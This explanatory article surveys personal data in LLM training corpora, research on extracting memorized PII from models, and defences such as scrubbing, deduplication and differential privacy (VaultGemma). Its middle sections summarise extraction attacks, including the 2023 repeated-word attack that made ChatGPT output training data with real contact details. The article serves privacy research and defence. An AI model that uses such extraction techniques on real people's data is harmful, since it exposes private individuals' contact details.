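# Personal information in the training data of large language models, and what the models memorize

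## Personal information in web-scale training data

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it on the pre-training corpus, an enormous body of text that comes mostly from the public web. Web pages contain real people's names, home addresses, phone numbers and medical histories, so the corpus does too, and models can reproduce some of this information.

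Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the actual next token. The model learns grammar, facts and style this way over trillions of tokens. The procedure treats the capital of France and a stranger's phone number the same way, because both are sequences of tokens and predicting either one better lowers the error.

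Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of more than 300 billion web pages that grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Scientific American reported that crawlers can reach almost anything that does not require a login, including blogs, personal pages and public LinkedIn profiles. Developers filter the archive before using it, but the Mozilla Foundation found that the filtering in popular versions is often focused on removing pornography and boilerplate such as menu text, and leaves much other problematic content in place.

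*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (Kaddour, Harris and colleagues, 2023), a review of open problems in the field, used the name "Unfathomable Datasets" for corpora too large for a human team to check. Developers relied on rules of thumb about sources and filters, and many had only a vague idea of what their models had trained on. The review listed personally identifiable information (PII) as one of several consequences, along with duplicated text and leaked test questions. It also cited an argument by El-Mhamdi and colleagues that strong performance typically requires a model to memorize some of its training data, so users will probably be able to extract PII that nobody detected.

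Larger corpora have made this harder. The largest corpus that Kaddour and colleagues listed held 6.3 trillion tokens. FineWeb, a public English corpus, holds more than 18.5 trillion, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). Reading FineWeb nonstop at 300 tokens a minute would take a person over 100,000 years.

### What the terms cover

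Personally identifiable information (PII) is the American term for details that identify a person or help to trace one, such as a name, an email address or a Social Security number. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses the much broader term "personal data", which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) gives the example of a medical corpus in which the word "vertebra" occurs in only one patient's records. A PII detector that looks for names and numbers will miss the word, but anyone who knows the corpus can use it to single out that patient. Most of the counts below cover only PII, and often only the few kinds with a fixed format, so they understate the amount of personal data in a corpus.

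People also confuse memorization with other ways a model can produce such details. When a chatbot prints someone's phone number, the number may have come from memorized training text, but it may also be a guess, an invention or something the system has just looked up.

Memorization is a model's retention of a specific training passage, shown by an unusually high probability of generating it. Extraction means getting the model to output that passage. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) prompted a model with the text that comes just before the target in the training data and had it output the most probable token at every step. They counted the target as memorized only if the output matched it exactly. Under this strict test, a model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numerical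 labels of devices on the internet).

A language model can combine harmless remarks to infer sensitive information that nobody ever wrote down. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case at the American retailer Target, whose analytics identified a teenager's pregnancy from mundane purchases.

Models also invent details, and an invented email address can look exactly like a real one. To tell them apart, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) checks a model's output against a list drawn from the Enron corpus, a public collection of about half a million emails. The list contains the 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that occur both in the original collection and in the processed copy used for training. A plausible address that is not on the list is no evidence of leakage from those emails.

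Finally, a system with a search function can copy a detail from a page it has just retrieved. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) ruled this out in its experiments by scanning all 1,801,350 lines of the text collection from which its system retrieved passages, and found none of the Enron contact details it was testing for. Cleaning the training data does not stop a system from retrieving a phone number from a live web page, and does little to stop a model from inferring details from context.

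### How much the text corpora hold

In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) made the broadest count, searching ten corpora for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They used regular expressions, which are patterns such as "three digits, three digits, four digits", and discarded likely mistakes, such as a "phone number" within 50 characters of "ISBN". They then checked about 100 hits of each kind in each corpus by hand, where there were that many, and multiplied the total number of hits by the share that were genuine to estimate the real count. In mC4-en, the English part of a multilingual web corpus, 6.2 billion strings matched the phone pattern and 66% of the checked sample were real, which gives an estimate of about 4.1 billion phone numbers.

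The table gives estimates for three corpora, and the figures in brackets are the share of hits confirmed by hand. RedPajama is an open imitation of the data behind Meta's LLaMA model, and the Pile combines 22 sources, ranging from web pages to patents and computer code. The last row comes from a newer count.

| Corpus | Audit | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| mC4-en | Elazar and colleagues | 201 million (92%) | 4.1 billion (66%) |
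| RedPajama | Elazar and colleagues | 35 million (100%) | 70 million (94%) |
| The Pile | Elazar and colleagues | 20 million (43%) | 38 million (65%) |
| The Pile | Subramani and colleagues | 12.6 million (77%) | 0.3 million (22%) |

The two estimates of email addresses in the Pile are within a factor of two of each other, but the estimates of phone numbers differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Subramani and colleagues accepted only numbers with valid North American area and exchange codes, and when they reviewed a sample of what the 2023 detector had flagged, they found almost no real phone numbers. Differences in sampling may explain part of the gap, but the Pile is also full of long numbers that look like phone numbers. For example, 2147483647, a common programming constant, begins with the area code of Dallas. The email counts are therefore fairly reliable, but the phone counts are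 unreliable for any corpus rich in code or scientific text. These figures also do not show how many people are affected, because offices have phone numbers too, one address can appear many times, and Elazar and colleagues could not estimate how much their patterns missed.

Counts also don't show what kinds of pages contain personal information. For *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (2023), Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues read the 100 documents with the most detections in C4, a filtered corpus made from one Common Crawl snapshot. Thirty-one were dumps of mobile phone numbers with their owners' full names, eight were American voter lists with addresses and voter numbers, and five were logs of bank transactions with account numbers. But about 98% of the documents with any detected personal information held six items or fewer, so deleting the worst pages would leave nearly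 all the affected ones in place.

The web also contains more sensitive information than phone numbers. In *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026) looked for facts that Japanese law specially protects, such as illness, disability and criminal record, when linked to an identifiable person. They started from 2.61 million Japanese web texts, of which 1.06 million contained a person's name. Two small language models screened these, then a larger one judged the 2,373 texts that both had flagged and kept 1,216. That is about one in 2,100 of the original texts, and probably a considerable undercount, because the team chose strict settings to avoid false alarms. One of the small models alone flagged 72,262 texts, and a hand check of 100 of them found 11% correct, which would imply nearly 8,000 texts containing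 such information.

Audits of whole corpora are becoming practical. Earlier researchers often had to use samples, in one case 1% of Common Crawl's files. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) indexed 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb-2, FineWeb's multilingual counterpart, and could search it in under two seconds. They did not use the index to count PII. The makers of FineWeb-2 mask email addresses and public IP addresses, but names and phone numbers may remain, as *EngGPT2* (2026) notes.

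### The CommonPool audit

Hong and colleagues examined the items themselves rather than only counting patterns. They studied DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. Its curators assembled it from Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and distribute it as a table of links and captions, so each user downloads the images from the links. In April 2025, Hong's team downloaded the small version, a random 0.1% sample of 12.8 million items.

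The auditors ran text-recognition software over the images, then searched that text and the captions using keywords and Presidio, Microsoft's PII detector. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions, but it also mistook random strings of digits for account numbers, so the auditors inspected the flagged documents before counting any. They found credit cards with security codes, driver's licences, passports, Social Security numbers and birth certificates, some of them children's.

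To estimate the number of résumés in the dataset, the auditors searched by keyword and found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing illegible, fake and irrelevant images left 805. The auditors then searched for each person online and kept a résumé only if a public profile or news item with the same name matched it on at least three further points, such as job title, city or graduation year. Scaling up the remaining 168 to the full dataset, with a margin for sampling error, gives between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of people whom the auditors could trace. The true number of résumés must be higher, since a keyword search misses some and many people have no public profile. Besides contact details, some of the 168 résumés listed the applicant's disability, religion, criminal record or children's birth dates.

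CommonPool's curators warned in the documentation that sensitive data was very likely present, and the download script blurs every face that an automatic detector has marked, unless the user switches this off. To test the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It reported a face in 1,445 images where the curators' tool had marked none, and a manual check confirmed human faces in 854 of these. At that rate, the full dataset contains at least 100 million images with unblurred faces, although most of the faces are very small. The text had no comparable safeguard, as the curators had not tried to remove email addresses or Social Security numbers.

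These numbers do not apply to language models. Developers use image-caption pairs to train image generators and systems that match pictures with words, and a text corpus would not normally include the contents of a photographed passport. But text corpora draw on the same archive, and the voter lists and phone dumps in C4 are direct evidence that text filters let comparable material through.

### Whether public information can still do harm

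Dataset builders can reply that all of this was already on the open web. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a predecessor of CommonPool, one of LAION-5B's creators said that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the dataset contained only links. Privacy laws in California and Oregon also exempt some publicly available information, though the GDPR has no such general exemption. The reply has some merit, since a person who posts a résumé wants strangers to read it, and the 168 in the audit all belonged to people with a public presence because of how the audit selected them.

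Hong and colleagues counter this with two ideas from privacy scholarship. Helen Nissenbaum's "contextual integrity" holds that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. A job applicant who discloses a disability to an employer has not agreed to every other use of that information. "Practical obscurity" is the protection people have when facts about them are accessible but scattered and hard to find. A scraper that gathers those facts in one place removes this protection, even if every fact was already public.

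It is hard to infer consent from old material. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports 2,342 Social Security numbers in a machine-learning collection of scanned documents. Many date from a time when employers routinely used these numbers to identify staff, and neither side could have foreseen that the paperwork would end up in such a collection. Copies also remain after people change their minds about sharing something. By April 2025, 21.4% of the image links in the CommonPool sample no longer worked, and in 19% of those cases the server refused access, yet the captions remained in the dataset and earlier users may still have the images. A single remaining address can be enough to expose someone hiding from a stalker or an abusive partner, a case that Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues raise.

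The objection seems right for datasets. Obscurity was lost in the audit when a small team with keyword searches and off-the-shelf software went from 12.8 million unsorted items to 168 people it could find online. The case is less direct for a trained model, because a model is not a searchable copy of its corpus, and the added harm depends on which details it will produce and for whom. Still, a person who deletes a page can expect it to drop out of search results in time, but the deletion does not change a model that has already memorized the text.

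## Experiments that extract personal data from language models

Before 2020, researchers had extracted training text only from small models or under artificial conditions, and most expected large models to reveal very little. A model that memorizes usually predicts its training text much better than new text, and large models showed almost no such gap on average. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a large model can still memorize some passages. They studied GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text.

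The team first had GPT-2 generate a large and varied set of texts, using three sampling methods. It then ranked the texts by six measures of whether GPT-2 gave them an unusually high probability compared with a reference, such as a second language model. A common phrase is probable under both models, so a text that is probable only under GPT-2 may well come from GPT-2's training data. The team took 100 top candidates from each of the 18 combinations of method and measure, and checked them with OpenAI's help. More than 600 of the 1,800 candidates were verbatim copies of training text, including 67% of those from the best combination.

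The copies included names, phone numbers and email addresses. In one case GPT-2 output a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all accurate. The person had put them online as contact information for a software project. Some of the extracted sequences occurred in only one training document, but a document can repeat a string many times, and OpenAI trained on the whole corpus about 12 times.

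### The ChatGPT experiment

The copies confirmed in the GPT-2 experiment amounted to about 0.00001% of the training data, largely because people had to check the candidates one at a time. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues automated the check in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), using searchable indexes of the training data. They counted an output as extracted only if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with that data. They chose this length by comparing a training dataset with news articles written after the dataset was created. Apart from quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure. When prompted with five-token snippets of Wikipedia, nine open models each produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token copies per billion tokens of output.

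The same approach recovered almost nothing from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it further to act as an assistant, so it normally answered a prompt instead of continuing it like a web page. The researchers then found a repetitive request that made the model stop responding conversationally and output text typical of the web. Because OpenAI kept its training data secret, the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of public web datasets. For $200 in query fees, they recovered more than 10,000 training examples, and they estimated that further queries would yield over ten times as many. The model output training text 150 times as often under this attack as in normal use.

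Schneier on Security's *Extracting GPT’s Training Data* (2023) quotes the researchers as saying that, in their strongest configuration, over 5% of ChatGPT's output consisted of direct 50-token copies of its training data. They also reported that real email addresses and phone numbers appeared "rather often".

Nasr and colleagues reported the flaw to OpenAI on August 30, 2023, and waited 90 days before publishing. 404 Media's *Google Researchers Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reported that OpenAI had patched the flaw and that the outlet's own attempt to repeat the attack failed. ChatGPT then began to flag requests to repeat words forever as violations of its terms of service, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. Refusing these requests blocks one way to extract the memorized text but leaves the text in the model. The researchers' online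 summary, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, argues that training a model to chat likewise hides memorization without removing it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, an overlapping team, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), again found that commercial models' safeguards against leakage were limited.

### What makes a detail easier to extract

Larger models reveal more personal data. The clearest figures come from *On the Privacy of LLMs*, which gave each model 5,000 blank email headers, with lines such as "From:" and "Subject:" left empty. It counted only contact details that it could find in the Enron emails in the models' training data. The paper compared four models from the Pythia family, which differ in size but share the same training data and design. The model with 160 million parameters output 6 real addresses per run on average,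 while the one with 1.4 billion, about nine times the size, output 263, or about 40 times as many. GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, output 374. It wrote 4,963 different addresses in all, so only 7.5% of them were verifiably real.

Repetition matters at least as much. Across all the models and prompts in that study, researchers recovered 3 of the 1,806 email addresses that occurred once in the training data (about 0.2%) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred 50 times or more (about 27%). The rate hardly changed up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply. An address in an email signature can easily pass 13 occurrences, because every message and quoted reply repeats it.

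The third factor is how closely the prompt matches the training text. When prompted with the first twelve words of real Enron emails instead of blank headers, GPT-J-6B output 180 real phone numbers per run, up from 76. Email addresses increased only slightly, from 374 to 413, probably because a blank header already looks like the start of an Enron email.

Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) used much longer prefixes in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They gave each model the 200 tokens before an email address, phone number or Twitter handle in English web passages from the Pile. GPT-J-6B exactly reproduced 726 of 4,695 email addresses (about 15%) and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers (about 17%). They then translated the prefixes into French, Italian, Spanish and German, and separately paraphrased the English prefixes. The table compares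 GPT-J, which was trained mostly on English, with Qwen2.5 7B, a multilingual model of similar size.

| Model and detail | Original English | Paraphrased English | Translations, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B, email addresses | 726 | 226 | 108 to 121 |
| GPT-J-6B, phone numbers | 495 | 50 | 5 to 21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, email addresses | 328 | 123 | 193 to 227 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, phone numbers | 285 | 31 | 10 to 61 |

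Paraphrasing the passages in the same language reduced the number of email addresses GPT-J reproduced by more than two thirds, and the number of phone numbers by nine tenths. Translating them reduced GPT-J's counts further, but Qwen still reproduced 59% to 69% as many email addresses as it did in English. Nazare and colleagues searched the web for 200 translated passages of each kind and found no exact copies, so the models had probably not trained on the translations. They conclude that multilingual models link different versions of a passage internally, and that a detail memorized in English can therefore be recovered in another language. But translation leaves names unchanged, so a model may be able to work out an email address from its owner's name.

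### When the prompt gives the answer away

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that most reported leakage comes from such cues. They measure a cue by the longest unbroken run of characters that the prompt and the target have in common:

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

Here s is the target, p is the prompt, LCS is the length of their longest common substring, and |s| is the length of the target. The calculation ignores capital letters, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, Luo and colleagues score the part before the @ sign (ℓ) and the domain without its ending (d) separately, then average the two scores by length:

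c = (|ℓ| × c(ℓ, p) + |d| × c(d, p)) / (|ℓ| + |d|)

Suppose the prompt is "Write to Marta Lindqvist at" and the target is the invented address m.lindqvist@example.org. Without the dot, the first part is "mlindqvist", which has ten characters, nine of which ("lindqvist") appear consecutively in the prompt. The domain, "example", has seven characters, and its longest match with the prompt is one letter. The cue is therefore (9 + 1) / (10 + 7), or 0.59. If the prompt also contained "example", the cue would be 16/17, or 0.94. If Marta's address were bluekettle77@example.org, the original prompt would give a cue of only 0.16, and a model that produced the address could hardly have guessed it from her name.

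Among targets with a cue below a given threshold, the hit rate is the share that the model reproduces exactly. Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models in 32 languages, prompting them with the 100 tokens before each email address or phone number in mC4, the models' training corpus. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 527 email addresses and 118 phone numbers, for overall hit rates of 1.08% and 0.23%. The average cue was 0.90 for the email addresses it reproduced and 0.50 for those it missed. At a threshold of 0.5, the hit rate for email addresses was close to zero in every language. Many of the phone numbers came after a fax number or another extension that differed by only a digit or two. The models reproduced a few details with almost no cue, including one Belarusian email address with a cue of zero.

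A model can memorize an address that contains its owner's name, so a high cue does not rule out memorization. Luo and colleagues therefore ran the same test on 16,826 records whose email addresses were absent from the training data. At each cue level, the models produced these unseen details about as often as those from the training data. This is convincing evidence that most of these models' hits were guesses.

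Luo and colleagues also tried membership inference, which tests whether a given passage was in the training data without trying to extract it, usually by checking whether the model gives the passage an unusually high probability. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5. Eight methods scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on passages containing email addresses. These low scores make membership inference a poor tool for finding out whether one's own details were in the training data. They are weaker evidence against memorization, because AUROC averages over all passages, and the GPT-2 experiment had already found memorized examples despite an unremarkable average.

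### Whether the earlier results survive

Luo and colleagues' models had memorized little, and the addresses in the test records may have been easier to guess, because each record had to contain a name that the team could link to the address. The team repeated the test with Enron emails on GPT-J, which was trained on a different corpus, and recovered 333 addresses, or 0.95% of those tested. The cue score averaged 0.77 for hits and 0.55 for misses, a much smaller gap than in the earlier test, and the team did not report GPT-J's hit rates by threshold. Cues clearly help GPT-J too, but these figures do not show how many of its hits depend on them.

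The phone numbers in Nazare and colleagues' experiment are harder to explain without memorization. If GPT-J had been adapting a fax number in the prompt, translation should have mattered little, because the digits are the same in French. GPT-J wrote a phone number after 1,547 of the 3,000 French prompts, but only 18 were correct, compared with 495 in English. Its correct answers depended on the original wording, which points to memorization. The paraphrases support this, since the team had instructed the paraphrasing model to keep names, numbers and web addresses intact. They are weaker evidence, though, because they also changed the order of names and other details, so a phone number may no longer have been the natural next item.

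The blank headers contain no names, so excluding prompts with high cues would not remove those 374 addresses. A model can still guess an address by writing a common name and adding "@enron.com", and *On the Privacy of LLMs* acknowledges that some of its addresses may have come from such guesses. Colleagues' phone numbers also often share their first six digits, which leaves only four to guess. But guessing does not easily explain why the study recovered 1.4% of the phone numbers that occurred once in the training data and 26% of those that occurred 46 times or more, since lucky guesses should be about equally common in both groups.

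Luo and colleagues have therefore given good reason to discount the email counts, though they have not overturned the GPT-J results. The discount should be largest for addresses that a model recovers from translated prompts, because translation keeps the names but changes the original wording. Qwen's email counts in other languages may be high partly because it is better at using names in those languages, and Nazare and colleagues did not control for this.

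### Comparing with text the model has never seen

A more general solution is to measure how often a model reproduces text that it cannot have memorized. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) call this a matched comparison. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and 5,000 similar passages from entries dated after its training data ends. They gave the model a 50-token prompt from each passage and tested whether it exactly reproduced the text that followed.

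The unseen passages, or controls, show how often a match can occur without memorization. For each candidate passage, the researchers calculate

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of controls. They treat the candidate as memorized only if p is no higher than a false-positive rate that they chose in advance. When the model always outputs its most probable token, each passage scores either 1 for an exact match or 0, so the lowest false-positive rate available depends on how many controls the model reproduces. For 10-token continuations this floor was 1.84%, which corresponds to 91 of the 5,000 controls, since (1 + 91) / 5,001 is 1.84%.

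The model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages at that length, against a floor of 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions reflect predictable text rather than memorization. The calculation does not identify which ones. With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, against a floor of 0.04%. The smaller share of predictable text supports Nasr and colleagues' choice of 50 tokens for the ChatGPT experiment, although the floor came from a single control that turned out to contain text from the training data.

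Most personal details are much shorter than that. Luo and colleagues allowed their models only 15 tokens to produce an email address or phone number, close to the length at which Cooper and colleagues found many false positives. But the 24% figure is for Wikipedia text, and the share for personal details could be higher or lower, because ten digits are usually harder to predict than ten tokens of an encyclopedia article, while an email address built from a name in the prompt is easier. A matched comparison for PII would need contact details that first appeared on the same kinds of pages after the model's training data ends. Luo and colleagues' test on unseen addresses comes close to this for their own models, but the GPT-J experiments have no such baseline.

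### The frontier models of 2026

None of these experiments measured the leakage rate of the most capable models of 2026. The 2026 studies of personal details used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, some of which were five years old. The ChatGPT experiment showed in 2023 that a commercial assistant could output real contact details, but the attack worked on only one of the commercial models that Nasr and colleagues tried, gpt-3.5-turbo.

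Extrapolating from the small models would be unreliable. Leakage rises with model size in the Pythia family, but it also depends on how often each detail occurs in the corpus, which outsiders cannot check when a developer keeps its training data secret. The secrecy also makes it hard to tell a memorized phone number from an invented one that happens to be real.

A model can memorize text that it almost never outputs, so a failed attack would not prove that the text wasn't memorized. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on *The Da Vinci Code*. Using a later book by the same author as a baseline, they found signs of memorization in 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% was likely to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts per passage.

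## Scrubbing, differential privacy and the VaultGemma model

A model cannot memorize a phone number that it never trains on, so many developers try to scrub the corpus before training, which means detecting personal details and deleting or masking them. How well scrubbing works depends on how well the software recognizes those details.

### How software finds personal details

Pattern matching, which produced most of the corpus counts, is fast and needs little compute, but it tends to produce false positives. It also misses details written in an unexpected form, such as "marta at example dot org", and works poorly for names, which have no fixed format.

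Named-entity recognition (NER) fills part of that gap. Developers train a neural network on sentences with the names, places and dates marked, and the network learns to use context to label them in new text. It can tell the surname Baker from the occupation if the sentence makes the difference clear. It does worse with initials, uncommon names and languages that were rare in its training data. Many tools, including the Presidio detector from the CommonPool audit, combine the two methods.

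OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free model that can run on a laptop, labels eight kinds of private detail, including names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall of 98% on a large synthetic benchmark, meaning that the filter found 98% of the private details in it. At that rate, a detector would miss about 4 million of the estimated 201 million email addresses in the web dataset mC4-en.

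Recall also depends heavily on context. The filter found 92% of phone numbers that came just after a phrase such as "my home landline number", but only 32% of those that stood alone. For addresses, the figures were 41% and 21%. This is a serious weakness for web text, because the worst pages in C4 were lists and dumps, which seldom introduce each number with such a phrase.

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) independently tested the filter on 32 benchmarks. The filter beat Presidio on every set of personal details that both tools processed. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of flagged items that were real, it averaged 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but only 0.49 for addresses and 0.40 for names. For names in Ukrainian and Persian text, it scored below 0.04. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the passages came from news and encyclopedic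 text, where many names belong to public figures, and the filter looks for private people. OpenAI's own synthetic tests gave a recall of 89% in Russian and 86% in Arabic.

Even a perfect detector of names and numbers would leave other identifying facts in place, like the word "vertebra" in the medical corpus. In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) added made-up drug names to synthetic patient records, ran Privacy Filter over the records and trained two models on the scrubbed records. The models generally memorized the drug names about as well as models trained on the unscrubbed records. The team got much better protection when a strong language model rewrote each record and replaced anything rare with a plausible invention, but this method requires a model call for every record and has no formal guarantee.

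### Where the 3% figure comes from

An earlier experiment compared scrubbing with differential privacy (DP), a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any one piece of data. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 models, which means training them further on a smaller collection of text. The three collections were cases from the European Court of Human Rights, Enron emails, and Yelp reviews of healthcare facilities.

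Each fine-tuned model generated about 4 million tokens. The team counted how much of the PII in the fine-tuning data appeared in this output, excluding details that the original GPT-2 could already produce. In a test that was harder for the defences, an attacker was given the scrubbed text and 100 candidates for a missing detail, and tried to pick the right one. The table gives the results for the court cases and GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

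| Measure | No defence | DP (ε = 8) | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of PII extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of generated PII that was real | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct picks from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Perplexity | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

The often-quoted 3% leakage rate applies to models fine-tuned on court cases with DP at ε = 8, a fairly loose setting, not to scrubbing or to models pre-trained with DP. With the same setting, GPT-2 Large leaked 2.3% of the PII in the Enron emails and 6.5% in the Yelp reviews.

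The 0% for scrubbing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lukas and colleagues used the same NER software to remove the PII and to count what leaked. A name that the software missed during scrubbing could also be missed in the count. They cite research in which an NER model found 84% to 93% of personal details after training on hand-labelled examples, and 77% without them. They base their conclusion that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leakage on those figures, because their own experiment could not show it.

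### Deduplication and near-copies

Since repetition makes a passage easier to extract, developers also remove repeated text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to do this. One finds any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once and deletes the extra copies. The other compares whole documents by the short word sequences they share and removes near-duplicates. In C4, one 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred more than 60,000 times.

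Before deduplication, over 1% of a model's unprompted output consisted of memorized passages. Deduplication cut this share roughly tenfold, and the model still predicted new text as well as before. But *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that deduplication stopped helping for passages that had occurred more than about 100 times in the original corpus. This is probably because some near-copies had survived.

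Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much near-copies contribute to memorization by planting 100-token passages, along with altered versions, in training data. A version with 10 tokens replaced added 60% to 65% as much memorization as an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced still added 13% to 19%. They then searched SlimPajama, a public corpus whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 versions that differed by about 10%. If the effects add up, those versions count for at least 1,800 exact copies, so deleting every exact copy would remove less than half of the effect of repetition.

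A phone number takes far fewer than 50 tokens, so the exact method does not remove it when it recurs in different surrounding text, for example on a personal page, in a club newsletter and in a court filing.

### How differential privacy works

DP does not depend on recognizing personal details at all. It limits the influence of every unit of training data, whatever the unit contains. The developer chooses the unit, which may be a passage, a document or everything from one person. A training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit, and for any set of possible results O,

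Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Training involves random choices, so each result has a probability. O could be the set of trained models that complete "Marta's number is" with her real number. Under the formula, including one unit in the training data can multiply the probability of getting such a model by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

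To achieve this, developers change the way the model learns. In ordinary training, the software calculates a gradient for each example: a list with one number per parameter, which shows how to adjust the model to predict that example better. It averages the gradients of a group of examples, called a batch, and updates the parameters. The private version, DP-SGD, works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of about B examples at random.
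2. Calculate the gradient of each example separately. If its overall length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise from a normal distribution to every number in the total.
5. Divide by B and update the parameters with the result.

In symbols, the update uses

g̃ = (1/B) × (Σ gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖) + σC × z)

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, z is a list of standard normal random numbers and σ sets the amount of noise. Clipping puts a ceiling on what one example can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. Drawing the batches at random helps too, because an observer cannot know whether an example took part in a given update. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over all the updates to give the final ε and δ.

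### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as the largest Gemma 2 model, after filtering out certain personal information. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one.

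To test for memorization, the team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted both exact matches and matches that differed by up to 10%. VaultGemma produced none, while every earlier Gemma model trained without DP produced some. This result is good evidence against long verbatim copying, but the test does not directly cover short details such as phone numbers, which a model could reproduce without getting the next 50 tokens right.

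Training with differential privacy greatly reduces the model's performance. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019. The scores are percentages on tests of easy school science (ARC-E), choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and general knowledge (TriviaQA).

| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
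|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that it performs as well as models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may have causes other than differential privacy, since Gemma 3 is a later design with a different training recipe.

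DP needs large batches because the noise is so large. VaultGemma's σ was 0.614, so across a billion parameters the noise in a single update has an overall length of about 0.614 × √1,000,000,000, or 19,000 times the clipping limit. One sequence can contribute no more than the limit, which is far less than the noise. But each batch held about 518,000 sequences. If many of them share a pattern, such as a rule of grammar, their contributions can add up to more than the noise, and the model learns the pattern.

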